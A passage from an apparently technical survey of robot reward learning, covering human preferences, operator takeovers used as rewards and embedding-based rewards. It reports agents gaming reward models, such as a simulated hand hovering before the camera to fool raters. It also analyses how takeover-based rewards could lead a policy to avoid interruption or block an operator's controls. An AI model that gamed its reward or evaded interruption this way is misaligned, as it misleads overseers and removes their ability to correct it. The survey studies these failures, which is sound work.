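Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games, first to imitate an expert player and then on up to 6,800 comparisons, most of them synthetic. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the games. Demonstrations mattered most where exploration was difficult. Without them, agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because a behaviour cannot be preferred if it never appears in a clip.

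The researchers then took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents against them from scratch. This never gave significantly better results than training the agent and reward model together, even though the reward models were already trained. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the results were much worse. The agents found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score plummeted.

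Ibarz and colleagues saw this failure persist only with frozen reward models. When labelling continues, the exploitative behaviour soon appears in new clips, raters mark it down, and the reward model changes. VICE's success classifier relies on the same remedy. However, a reward model that worked well for one agent may not be safe to reuse for another, and large-scale pretraining would need such reuse. A later section covers the theory of this over-optimisation.

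Agents did clearly worse with human labels than with synthetic ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The raters had tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed in a promising direction, but this created what the researchers call "reward pits", where agents repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also marked the agent down for dying, although dying does not lower the game score.

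### Raters judge what the camera shows

Continued labelling can't fix an error that raters don't notice. In OpenAI's best-known example, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters could not judge depth from the video and preferred these clips. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

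The reward model in this case correctly predicted what people would choose. A real grasp and a fake one looked the same from that camera angle, so more comparisons of the same videos would have reinforced the mistake, and the researchers had to change what the raters saw.

Some qualities don't show up on video. The standard rewards for the simulated robots penalise large motor forces, but Christiano and colleagues (2017) removed that penalty because raters cannot see forces. A video of a robot arm putting a cup on a shelf may likewise not show how hard the gripper is squeezing. Short clips also hide what happened before and after. Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent got into its situation. Longer clips give more context and more information per comparison, but they take longer to watch.

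### Getting more from each judgement

At 700 comparisons per task and four seconds per comparison, 1,000 tasks would take about 780 hours of labelling, and comparing longer robot videos would take far more time. Training a single reward model on comparisons from many tasks, as *Robometer* does, can reduce this labelling. Other methods get more training out of each label.

Whenever the reward model changes, the rewards attached to the agent's earlier attempts become out of date. The 2017 method therefore trained mostly on fresh attempts, which wasted the older ones. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) stores everything the agent has done and recalculates all the rewards after each update to the reward model, so the agent can keep learning from old attempts.

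PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before anyone compares clips, because an untrained agent's random twitching gives people little to judge. During this phase, the agent earns an intrinsic reward for reaching situations unlike those it has stored:

r_t = log ‖ s_t − s_t^(k) ‖

where s_t^(k) is the k-th closest stored situation to s_t.

With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as training on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. With human raters, it learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, whereas training the same type of simulated robot in 2017 had taken 900. The researchers did the labelling and judged the results by eye, so the two backflips may not be equally good.

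Human judgement can be useful even when a hand-written reward is available. In another test, a simulated two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward got the maximum score while using only one leg. A walker trained with PEBBLE used both legs after 200 human comparisons.

In *reward sketching*, a method from DeepMind, a person moves through a video of a robot and draws a curve showing how close the task is to completion at each frame. In the cup task, the curve might rise as the arm grasps and lifts the cup, then drop if the cup slips. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) reports that one person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

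People largely agreed on which moments in a video were better, but drew their curves on different scales. The reward model therefore learns mainly from the order. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at moment q than at moment t, the ranking part of the loss is

max(0, r̂(t) − r̂(q) + 0.1)

which falls to zero once the model scores q at least 0.1 above t. A second part of the loss trains the model to separate successful moments from unsuccessful ones.

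The trained reward model can then score every stored recording, including those made for other tasks. Cabi and colleagues had collected over 400 hours of video from human operators, scripted programs and earlier policies. They trained new policies entirely from stored data, and some lifted or stacked objects better than the human operators did. This is promising for pretraining because the labelling needed for each task stays fixed while the amount of usable data grows.

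Early reward models gave high rewards to some unwanted behaviour, which policies exploited. People usually had to sketch examples of this behaviour and retrain two or three times per task. Sketching also works poorly for some tasks. Walking has no steady progress to draw because it repeats the same movements, and it is hard to tell from a progress curve whether the robot moved at the right speed.

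### A vision-language model as the rater

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the human rater in PEBBLE with a vision-language model. The user supplies only a sentence describing the goal. The system picks two images from the agent's experience and asks the model to describe how well each one achieves the goal. It then feeds this analysis back and asks which image is better, or whether there is no discernible difference. The reward model trains only on pairs where the vision-language model preferred one image.

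The method learned seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to folding a cloth, with the same prompt template. Wang and colleagues asked for comparisons because vision-language models give noisy and inconsistent scores. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues instead that rating one attempt at a time makes better use of the model.

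*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested comparisons and ratings on seven Meta-World tasks, with about 5,000 labels per task. Policies succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time with comparisons and 37.0 per cent with ratings, against 69.6 per cent with the simulator's own sparse reward.

Poor labels are part of the reason. Ni and colleagues checked how often a vision-language model preferred the example that was closer to completing the task:

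| Shown to the model | Correct | Wrong | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of images | 41.6% | 15.6% | 42.8% |
| Pairs of videos | 51.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% |

When the vision-language model gave a preference label, the label was correct about 73 per cent of the time with images and 77 per cent with videos. A reward model can average out some random errors, but it will learn any mistake that the vision-language model makes consistently.

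CoRe combines preferences with rewards written as code. A language model writes several candidate reward functions, and the system keeps the one that agrees most often with the preference labels. It then adds the output of a reward model trained on video comparisons. In a hammering task, selecting the code by task completion alone favoured a reward that put too much weight on the nail's position, and the arm learned to hit the nail with the hammer's handle.

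With 500 labels per task, CoRe succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time, compared with 99.3 per cent for Meta-World's hand-written dense rewards. Most of that performance seems to come from the code-based reward, which alone averaged about 83 per cent over the seven tasks, while the learned reward alone averaged about 59 per cent.

CoRe removes the work of writing a reward by hand, but its code still needs measurements such as the position of the nail. When the team moved the policies to a real arm, it used printed markers to locate objects in the drawer, dial and hammer tasks, and the arm succeeded on 70 to 90 per cent of attempts.

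### Steering a pretrained agent

Preferences can also adjust an agent that already has broad skills. Developers of language models commonly pretrain on a large collection of human text, fine-tune on chosen examples and then train on preferences. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, 2024) applied the same sequence to an agent that plays Bleeding Edge, a team combat video game.

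Their agent learned to turn screen images into controller actions by imitating 9,875 hours of human play. At the start of a match, players run to one of three jump pads that launch them onto the main island. The pretrained agent reached a pad in 56 per cent of attempts. Fine-tuning on 300 good examples, split equally among the pads, raised this to 89 per cent. The researchers then used preferences to teach it to choose a particular pad. A program supplied the comparisons, ranking the chosen pad above the others, any pad above none, and faster attempts above slower ones.

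The reward model reused the agent's internal representation of the game. With about 100 comparisons, it predicted more than 90 per cent of preferences correctly on new attempts. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label that many comparisons in under an hour. The model also beat a version built on random features at every number of comparisons tested. This is some of the clearest evidence that pretraining helps a reward model learn preferences from fewer comparisons, though the labels came from a program and contain none of the errors that people make.

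Learning to act on the preferences took longer. After 9,600 attempts, or about a day of play, the agent reliably chose the left pad, but an agent trained to choose the right pad reached it only about 40 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned agent almost never reached the right pad from the starting points on the right, so in half of its attempts it had almost no successes to learn from. Before starting reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore had the agent imitate the 20 per cent of attempts that the reward model scored highest. It then learned to choose the right pad in the same amount of training. As with success labels, an agent that rarely produces the desired behaviour needs some other help before reinforcement learning.

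### Better in what respect?

Raters can find it hard to say which of two attempts is better overall. Suppose a robot has to move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. In one attempt it uses the spatula but drops the toast, and in another it delivers the toast but touches it with its gripper. Raters who care about different things will choose differently, so the reward model will learn from contradictory labels.

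Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let raters name their own criteria, such as speed, hygiene or careful placement, and choose a winner on each. One reward model handles them all by taking the name of the criterion, l, as an extra input:

P(A ≻ B on l) = exp(R(A, l)) / (exp(R(A, l)) + exp(R(B, l)))

The policy then trains on the recorded attempts, including poor ones, and their scores on each criterion, so it learns which behaviour goes with which scores. When the robot is in use, the operator asks for high scores on the criteria that matter.

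On four real-robot tasks, this method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 attempts per method on each task. When setting a table, policies trained on success alone learned to put the plates in the right places but often dropped them.

The advantage over ordinary preferences was less consistent in simulation. With the same number of comparisons, the two methods had success rates of 84 and 79 per cent on an object-arranging task, a difference within the margin of error. The gap was much larger on a task where the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The training data contained fast placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The policy with separate criteria combined the two and placed nuts on the right peg faster than any example in its training data, while the policy trained on overall preferences did not.

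For the toast task, raters compared 295 pairs of attempts and gave more than 1,477 verdicts across 41 criteria. They watched each pair of videos once and then judged it on about five criteria, so each verdict took about half as long as a single overall preference, although each pair took longer in total.

The criteria also changed as the robot improved. When it was learning to fold shorts, raters first checked whether the robot had made each fold, and later judged wrinkles and alignment. But the policy accepts only the criteria it was trained on, so a new one has no effect until the next round.

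## Can a human intervention serve as a reward?

People usually give preferences after an attempt is over, but an operator supervising a robot judges it while it works and takes the controls when something looks wrong. Each takeover shows roughly when the policy went wrong and what a person would do instead. Training methods may use the person's actions, the decision to step in, or both.

### Copying the correction

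DAgger, an imitation method from 2011, tackles compounding errors by collecting an expert's actions in the situations the learner reaches. The expert has to supply those actions without being fully in control, which is awkward for a human driver. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the policy drive until the person sees it entering an unsafe situation. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control.

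The system stores only what the policy could observe and what the person did during each takeover. It adds these pairs to the original demonstrations and trains a new policy to copy them all. It discards the policy's own driving, including the mistake that prompted the takeover. The new policy therefore learns how to recover from trouble, but it gets no signal that the action before the takeover was bad.

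Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road, while a policy trained by plain imitation collided once and left the road six times. The test covered only five obstacle layouts, so it is weak evidence. The HG-DAgger policy also copies the corrections, even clumsy ones.

### Penalising the takeover

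It is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver may brake hard just before a collision, but a good policy would avoid getting that close in the first place. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, therefore turn the takeover itself into a reward:

r_t = −1 if the person takes over at the next step, and 0 otherwise

The system stores every step with its reward, whether the policy or the person was in control. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise the total reward, which means avoiding takeovers. The highest possible return is 0, when nobody steps in during a rollout. The person's actions are useful data, but the policy can learn better ones.

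On a real robot arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding in all 20 test attempts after about 20 minutes of training. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95 per cent success. For both tasks, training started from five imperfect demonstrations and used no task reward.

The researchers used simulated operators to vary skill at the task separately from judgement about when to intervene. In a task where a two-legged robot has to walk, accurate judgement made up for poor control. The operator's own walking scored about 20, on a scale where a strong expert scores 100. When the operator intervened according to an accurate estimate of the task's value, RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger scored 12. When the operator intervened at random, RLIF scored 19.

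Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

V\* is the value of the best policy, V_exp is the value of the operator's behaviour, and V_ref is the value of the reference policy the operator uses to judge the robot. The operator tolerates actions that are worse by up to δ, and ε measures how often the learned policy acts differently from the operator or the reference policy. The corresponding limit for DAgger contains only the operator's shortfall, V\* − V_exp. RLIF therefore has an advantage when people judge better than they act. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 100 times δε, so small faults that the operator tolerates at every step can add up.

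The proof assumes that the operator's takeovers depend on an action's true value for the task. In the model, the operator takes over with probability β > 0.5 after a sufficiently bad action and 1 − β otherwise. The average penalty for a bad action therefore exceeds that for an acceptable one by β − (1 − β) = 2β − 1. This gap is 0.9 when β = 0.95 and 0.2 when β = 0.6, and it would be zero if the operator took over equally often after bad and acceptable actions.

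### Learning values from disagreements

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduces HACO, a driving method that uses both the person's decision to step in and the action they take. At each step, HACO stores the situation, the policy's proposed action, whether the person took over and, if so, what they did, but it stores no task reward.

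From these records, HACO trains a "proxy" value function Q. During a takeover, training raises Q for the person's action and lowers it for the policy's proposal by minimising

Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, person's action)

Bootstrapping without the task reward then spreads these values to earlier situations. If a driver repeatedly steers away from a traffic cone, approaching the cone becomes less valuable wherever the policy tends to keep driving towards it.

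HACO also charges a cost at the first step of each takeover:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the policy's action and the person's action)

Each action is a list of numbers for steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if both actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. A second value function, Q_int, estimates the total future cost. The policy is trained to maximize Q − Q_int while keeping its actions varied, which helps it explore.

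After about 50 minutes of supervised driving in a simulator, HACO reached its destination on 83 per cent of unseen roads. The human supervisor was in control for about 28 per cent of the 30,000 training steps. The best conventional reinforcement learning method succeeded 82 per cent of the time, but it needed a hand-written reward and a million training steps. It also committed about 2,770 safety violations during training, compared with about 30 for HACO. HG-DAgger succeeded 4 per cent of the time in its single run.

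HACO's cars drove slowly and gave way often. Li and colleagues attribute this to the drivers, who usually rescued the car by slowing it down. Because the value function was learned entirely from these takeovers, it reflected the drivers' habits as well as their aims.

### Corrections with a success reward

The strongest real-robot results come from HIL-SERL, the system described in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It uses human corrections, but its reward comes from a success detector rather than from the takeover. For each task, an operator spends about five minutes collecting roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on them gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete. Tasks that involve grasping also have a small penalty for unnecessary gripper movements.

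Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises while an operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or seems likely to fail. The system keeps one store for demonstrations and another for practice, and draws half of every training batch from each. It puts corrections in both stores but the policy's own actions only in the practice store, so corrections come up more often in training. The algorithm learns from all this data by estimating which actions lead to the success reward.

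HIL-SERL succeeded in every test attempt on every task, including installing computer memory, assembling a shelf and threading a timing belt. Most tasks took one to two and a half hours of training, and the belt took six. Imitation policies, most of them trained by HG-DAgger on a similar number of corrections, had an average success rate of 49.7 per cent.

Tests on two of the tasks separate the effect of the corrections from that of the success reward:

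| Training | Memory insertion | Car dashboard assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and corrections, copied without a reward | 29% | 41% |
| Success reward and 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% |
| Success reward only | 0% | 0% |
| Success reward, demonstrations and corrections | 100% | 100% |

Without corrections, the policy failed completely on the dashboard task, even with many more demonstrations than usual. Corrections cover the situations the policy reaches and lead it to successes it would rarely find alone. Without the reward, the policy had no way to improve on the corrections. Because corrections and reward depend on each other, the gain cannot be split into a fixed share for each. Corrections are not always necessary, though, since the robot learned to flip an object in a pan from demonstrations and the reward alone.

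HIL-SERL's policies took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 for imitation, mainly because discounting makes the reward for success larger the sooner it comes.

Corrections can also mislead the value function. Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training. The value function may then assign a high value to the state before the takeover, even though the policy could not have succeeded from there alone. Brief corrections worked better, with the robot exploring on its own in between.

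*Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes how researchers have since applied similar methods to pretrained vision-language-action policies. Some developers use corrections in place of a reward they lack. In *Learning to Fold* (2026), an entrant in a clothes-folding competition had no reward or value function for the real robot, so they treated each takeover as evidence of a recent failure and each correction as a better-than-average action. RECAP, the training method behind π\*0.6, also marks corrections as good actions.

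### When the robot asks for help

An operator who decides when to step in has to watch all the time, so several systems try to predict when a takeover is needed. They differ mainly in how they detect trouble.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot ask for help when its situation is unfamiliar or risky. The system trains several policies on different samples of the data and measures unfamiliarity by how much their actions differ. Risk is 1 minus the estimated chance of success, with later success counting for less. This estimate requires checking whether the robot has reached its goal, so the method still relies on a success label. The user chooses how often the robot should ask for help. If the user chooses 1 per cent of steps, the system sets each threshold so that the highest 1 per cent of past scores on that measure exceed it. The robot resumes control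 once its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen.

In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when the person chose the moments to intervene. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often but kept them in control for longer, so they supplied about twice as many actions per successful attempt. Some of the gain may come from that extra data.

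It matters more that robots can ask for help when one person supervises several of them. In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. Teams completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger, which has robots request help, and 5.1 when people had to monitor the robots themselves. ThriftyDAgger's users also played a memory game between requests.

Sirius, a system for robots already in use, lets the operator decide when to intervene. According to Wan and colleagues, it weights the recorded corrections by how reliable the robot has been in similar situations. Its successor, Sirius-Fleet, uses models that forecast future camera images to predict failures across a group of robots, and relaxes its thresholds as the policies improve.

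Many of these triggers depend on the current policy, so developers have to recalibrate them after each round of training. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, avoid this by using progress scores from Robometer, which judges the video rather than the policy. The system asks for help in either of two cases:

- **Lost progress:** over the last 75 scores, progress falls almost steadily and is at least 0.05 below its recent peak, as when the robot drops an object.
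- **No progress:** the last 225 scores show no upward trend, as when the robot keeps missing a grasp.

A person then finishes the attempt, and the policy learns by imitating the corrections. Training never maximises Robometer's progress score, so the policy gets no direct benefit from inflating it. Errors in the score still matter, because a failure scored as progress doesn't trigger a request for help.

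The researchers chose these settings in simulation and used them unchanged on four real-robot tasks. After two rounds of corrections, the success rate rose from 65 to 80 per cent for stacking blocks, from 20 to 40 for putting a marker in a cup, from 35 to 45 for moving bread and from 75 to 90 for emptying a basket. ThriftyDAgger did worse on three tasks and slightly better on the bread task. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so gaps of 5 or 10 points could be chance.

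Reward-DAgger can react only after something has gone wrong, and it may take several seconds to detect that the robot is stuck. That delay is acceptable after a missed grasp, but it is too long when the arm is about to knock over a glass.

### Late takeovers and ambiguous silence

People are also slow to react. RLIF's real robot acted ten times a second, and the penalty fell on the action just before the takeover. If an operator took half a second to respond, the penalty would land about five actions after the mistake. By then the policy might already be correcting itself, so the penalty would fall on a good action. Bootstrapping carries some of the penalty back to the original mistake, but it cannot remove the penalty on the good action. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks in which people cannot quickly recognise danger and respond.

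An operator's patience and judgement can also affect the results. In one HACO run, the driver stepped in less often and kept control for longer each time. Success was 40 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the usual, more frequent takeovers. In RLIF's walking task, the score with the weakest operator fell from 103 to 34 when the operator judged the robot by a value function learned from very poor walking.

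The absence of a takeover is even harder to interpret, because RLIF gives the same reward of 0 whether the robot is working well, the operator is looking elsewhere or the mistake is out of sight. If the operator misses mistakes at random, the penalty is weaker but still discourages them. If the operator consistently misses one kind of mistake, such as a gripper squeezing too hard, the reward doesn't teach the policy to avoid it.

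### Being left alone is not the same as doing the task

Suppose a robot arm tries to put a cup on a shelf and needs help in three out of ten attempts. Under RLIF's reward, ignoring discounting, its average return is −0.3. An arm that never moves gets 0, unless the operator treats standing still as a mistake and steps in. The reward therefore describes the task only if the operator intervenes in every kind of failure to do it.

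HACO's experiments show that this problem can arise in practice. When Li and colleagues replaced the graded takeover cost with a flat cost of 1, the trained car stayed at its starting point and never completed a route. They attribute this to late takeovers, which made it hard for the policy to learn which actions were at fault. When they removed the cost, the car drove towards the edge of the road. Doing this during training had forced the person to take over, and the proxy value function assigned high values to the person's driving. A policy can therefore learn to avoid takeovers at the expense of the task, or to provoke them. Each result comes from a single run, and neither version used exactly RLIF's reward.

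RLIF's successes with the peg and the cloth show that an attentive operator who supervises the robot throughout can prevent the problem, at least on short tasks. Those attempts lasted at most five seconds.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied a related problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or do more valuable work outside. People sometimes have to bring it in from the rain, so it may learn to stay indoors to avoid interruptions. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property under certain conditions because it estimates the value of the best next action, even if a person forces a different one. Sarsa, which learns from the action actually taken, needs a modification. El Mahdi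 El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) extended the analysis to several agents learning together, where interrupting one can distort what the others learn. They showed that agents able to detect interruptions can avoid this by discarding the affected experience.

This theory assumes a task reward that is separate from the interruptions. RLIF uses the interruption itself as the reward, so Q-learning would not make its policy indifferent to interruption. If the robot could block the operator's controls, doing so would earn the maximum return. HIL-SERL is closer to the theory's assumptions because a success detector defines the goal, while takeovers change the data it learns from. However, the proof for Q-learning does not cover the neural networks HIL-SERL uses, and the HIL-SERL experiments did not test whether its policies learned to avoid or provoke takeovers.

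## When can distance to a goal in an embedding serve as a reward?

Success labels, preferences and interventions all require a person or a trained model to judge what the robot does, whereas a reward based on embeddings requires only a picture or description of the finished task. An embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network produces for an image, video or text. The network is trained so that similar inputs have embeddings that are close together. The reward increases as the embedding of the robot's current camera image gets closer to the embedding of the goal.

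Let φ(o_t) be the embedding of the current image and φ(g) the embedding of a picture of the goal. The simplest reward is the negative distance between them:

r_t = −‖ φ(o_t) − φ(g) ‖

This is 0 when the two embeddings coincide and falls as they move apart. A goal in words needs a second network, ψ, that places text in the same space as images. The usual reward is then the cosine similarity between the image and the task description l:

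r_t = φ(o_t) · ψ(l) / ( ‖φ(o_t)‖ ‖ψ(l)‖ )

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom cancels the effect of their lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0.

Both formulas give a dense reward without labels for any task that a user can picture or describe. But a short distance does not always mean that the task is nearly finished. Whether it does depends on how the network learned its embedding.

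### Imagined goals

Raw pixel distance works badly as a reward. Once a cup is more than its own width from its position in the goal image, the cups in the current and goal images no longer overlap, and the pixel difference is about the same at 10 centimetres as at 50. The reward therefore gives the arm no information about which way to move the cup until it is almost in place.

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) instead measured distance in the embedding of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. For most of the simulated tasks, the autoencoder learned from 10,000 images that the robot collected by moving at random. The system then drew random points in the embedding as practice goals, and the reward was the negative distance between the current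 image's embedding and the goal. The system could also recompute the reward of a recorded step for a different goal, so the robot could learn about many goals from each attempt. After training, a user could set a new goal by supplying a picture.

A real robot arm learned to push a puck to an average of 4.5 centimetres from its target, using about 25,000 steps of experience. A version of hindsight experience replay that used pixel distance as its reward left the puck an average of 14.9 centimetres away. Each average comes from 15 attempts.

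The embedding was reliable only for scenes like those in its training images. As the policy improved, it reached new scenes whose embeddings could be arbitrary, so Nair and colleagues kept retraining the autoencoder on fresh images. An autoencoder trained on images of one table would probably be of little use in a kitchen, so this version is a poor candidate for a general reward.

### Learning distance from video

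*Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017) describes an embedding that learns from unlabelled video. Training takes three frames at a time: an anchor a, a positive p that should lie near the anchor, and a negative n that should lie farther away. The loss is

max(0, ‖φ(a) − φ(p)‖² − ‖φ(a) − φ(n)‖² + 0.2)

which reaches zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by a margin of 0.2. In the multi-view version, the anchor and the positive show the same moment from two cameras, while the negative shows a different moment. The network therefore has to disregard the viewpoint and represent what has changed in the scene. In the single-view version, the positive is simply a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor.

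In one test, a network had to find the moment in one video of pouring that matched a given moment in another. The alignment error was 18.8 per cent with two camera views and 25.8 per cent with one, but most video on the internet has only one view.

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, found that single-view training of this kind gives an uneven distance. It can rise in the middle of a video even though the task is advancing, and a robot that follows the reward may get stuck at such a bump. Their method, VIP, trains the distance to behave like a value function. It uses clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities, and treats the last frame of each clip as the goal. Every earlier frame costs one step, and bootstrapping pushes the distances towards this relation:

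distance now ≈ 1 + γ × distance one frame later

The distance then approximates the discounted number of frames left. Training also pulls the first frame of each clip towards the goal, which links scenes far apart in time. VIP needs no robot data and no record of anyone's actions, so it can learn from human video, which is far more plentiful.

Ma and colleagues tested VIP in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, such as opening a cupboard. A planner tried action sequences in the simulator and kept those with the highest reward. With VIP's reward, it solved about 30 per cent of the tasks, and 44 per cent when it could try more sequences. With rewards from other pretrained embeddings, trying more sequences often made the results worse, because the planner found scenes that scored well without being close to the goal. Reinforcement learning succeeded 40 per cent of the time with VIP's reward, but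 solved no tasks with a sparse success reward and the same embedding.

The researchers also used VIP on a real arm with about 20 demonstrations per task. They compared plain imitation with a version that gave more weight to the steps VIP rewarded highly:

| Task | Plain imitation | Imitation weighted by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% |
| Place a toy melon | 10% | 60% |
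| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only ten attempts, but the improvement appears on all four tasks. Rewards from R3M, an earlier embedding trained on the same human videos, helped with the drawer and the bottle but led to no successes with the melon or the towel. A VIP embedding trained from scratch on just the 20 demonstrations failed on every task, so the large collection of human video was essential.

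### Goals in words

VIP needs a picture of the finished task, which may be awkward to produce before anyone has done it. With CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, the goal can be a sentence instead. CLIP's image network and text network are trained together on captioned images. Training raises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of matching images and captions and lowers it for mismatched ones.

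Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) combined this objective with VIP's in *LIV*. They started from CLIP and continued training on 90,000 captioned clips of people working in kitchens. CLIP's objective alone would have matched each caption only to the clip's last frame. VIP's objective also uses the earlier frames, so similarity to the goal tends to rise as the task advances. A user can give the model either a sentence or an image as the goal. *LIV* reports that the model often gave sensible rewards for robot videos, although this training included no robots, and that its rewards worked better in planning tests than earlier rewards based on language.

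Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used an unmodified CLIP model to train a simulated humanoid to match a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward at every step was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the sentence and of an image of the robot. The humanoid learned five of eight poses with a success rate of 100 per cent, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. An attempt counted as a success if one of the researchers judged that the robot held the pose for at least half of the time.

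Success depended on the size of the CLIP model that supplied the reward. On the kneeling task, the largest public version gave 100 per cent success, and three smaller versions gave none. The reward's agreement with human labels had improved steadily with size, so a moderately better reward model was enough for the agent to learn a task it had otherwise failed to learn at all.

Rocamonde and colleagues also proposed a correction for image features that have nothing to do with the task. The user writes a second, neutral sentence, such as "a humanoid robot". Let s, g and b be the embeddings of the image, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, each scaled to length 1. The corrected reward is

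R = 1 − ½ ‖ α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g ‖²

where proj(s) is the point nearest to s on the line through b and g. With α = 0, this is ordinary cosine similarity. With α = 1, only the position between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling" counts, so a change in the colour of the floor should matter less. The direction between two sentences may also miss something relevant, so the researchers treated α as a setting to tune. Intermediate values brought the kneeling reward closer to human labels, but the main results for the eight poses did not use the correction.

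LAMP, a method covered in a later section, uses similarity between video and text to pretrain agents.

### Rewarding progress instead of closeness

Even with a good embedding, developers have to decide how to compute the reward from it. Suppose a robot arm has picked up a cup by the rim and can't place it on the shelf because the gripper is in the way. The arm has to put the cup down, let go, grip it by the side and lift it again. Let Φ be a score from 0 to 1 for closeness to the goal, starting at 0.6 because the cup is already near the shelf. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the table compares two rewards for each step: Φ itself after the step, and its discounted change, γΦ(after) − Φ(before).

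| Step | Closeness after the step | Discounted change |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cup on the table | 0.4 | −0.24 |
| Let go | 0.3 | −0.13 |
| Grip the side | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Lift it to the shelf | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Place it on the shelf | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| **Discounted total** | **2.16** | **−0.01** |
| **Total for staying still for five steps** | **2.46** | **−0.25** |

If the reward is closeness itself, the arm earns more by staying still than by completing the task. The gap grows if an attempt ends as soon as it succeeds, because the motionless arm keeps earning 0.6 per step, up to a total of 6. Using negative distance as the reward makes this problem less likely, since every extra step spent away from the goal lowers the total reward. If distance is 1 − Φ, staying still is better over five steps (−1.64 against −1.93) but worse with no time limit (−4 against −1.93).

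The discounted change avoids the problem. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding it to a task's own reward leaves the best policy unchanged. This is potential-based shaping, and Φ is the potential. The proof rests on a cancellation. Each step adds the closeness of the new situation and the next step subtracts it again, so over five steps only the two ends remain:

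total = γ⁵Φ(end) − Φ(start)

The detour itself does not lower the total. The totals in the table still differ because the arm ends in different places. Setting closeness to 0 once an attempt is over removes that difference, and both totals become −0.6. Since every policy receives this same constant, it cannot change which policy is best. If the task's own reward is 1 for success, regripping earns an extra 0.9⁴ = 0.66 and staying still earns nothing more.

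Shaping alone therefore cannot define a task, because all policies would tie without the reward for success. Shaping gives feedback at every step, which can make learning much faster. But a poor potential can slow learning, because the arm loses reward for putting the cup down long before it discovers that doing so leads to success.

VIP pays the plain change in closeness, without the discount. Ma and colleagues show that this is a mixture:

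Φ(after) − Φ(before) = (1 − γ)Φ(after) + [γΦ(after) − Φ(before)]

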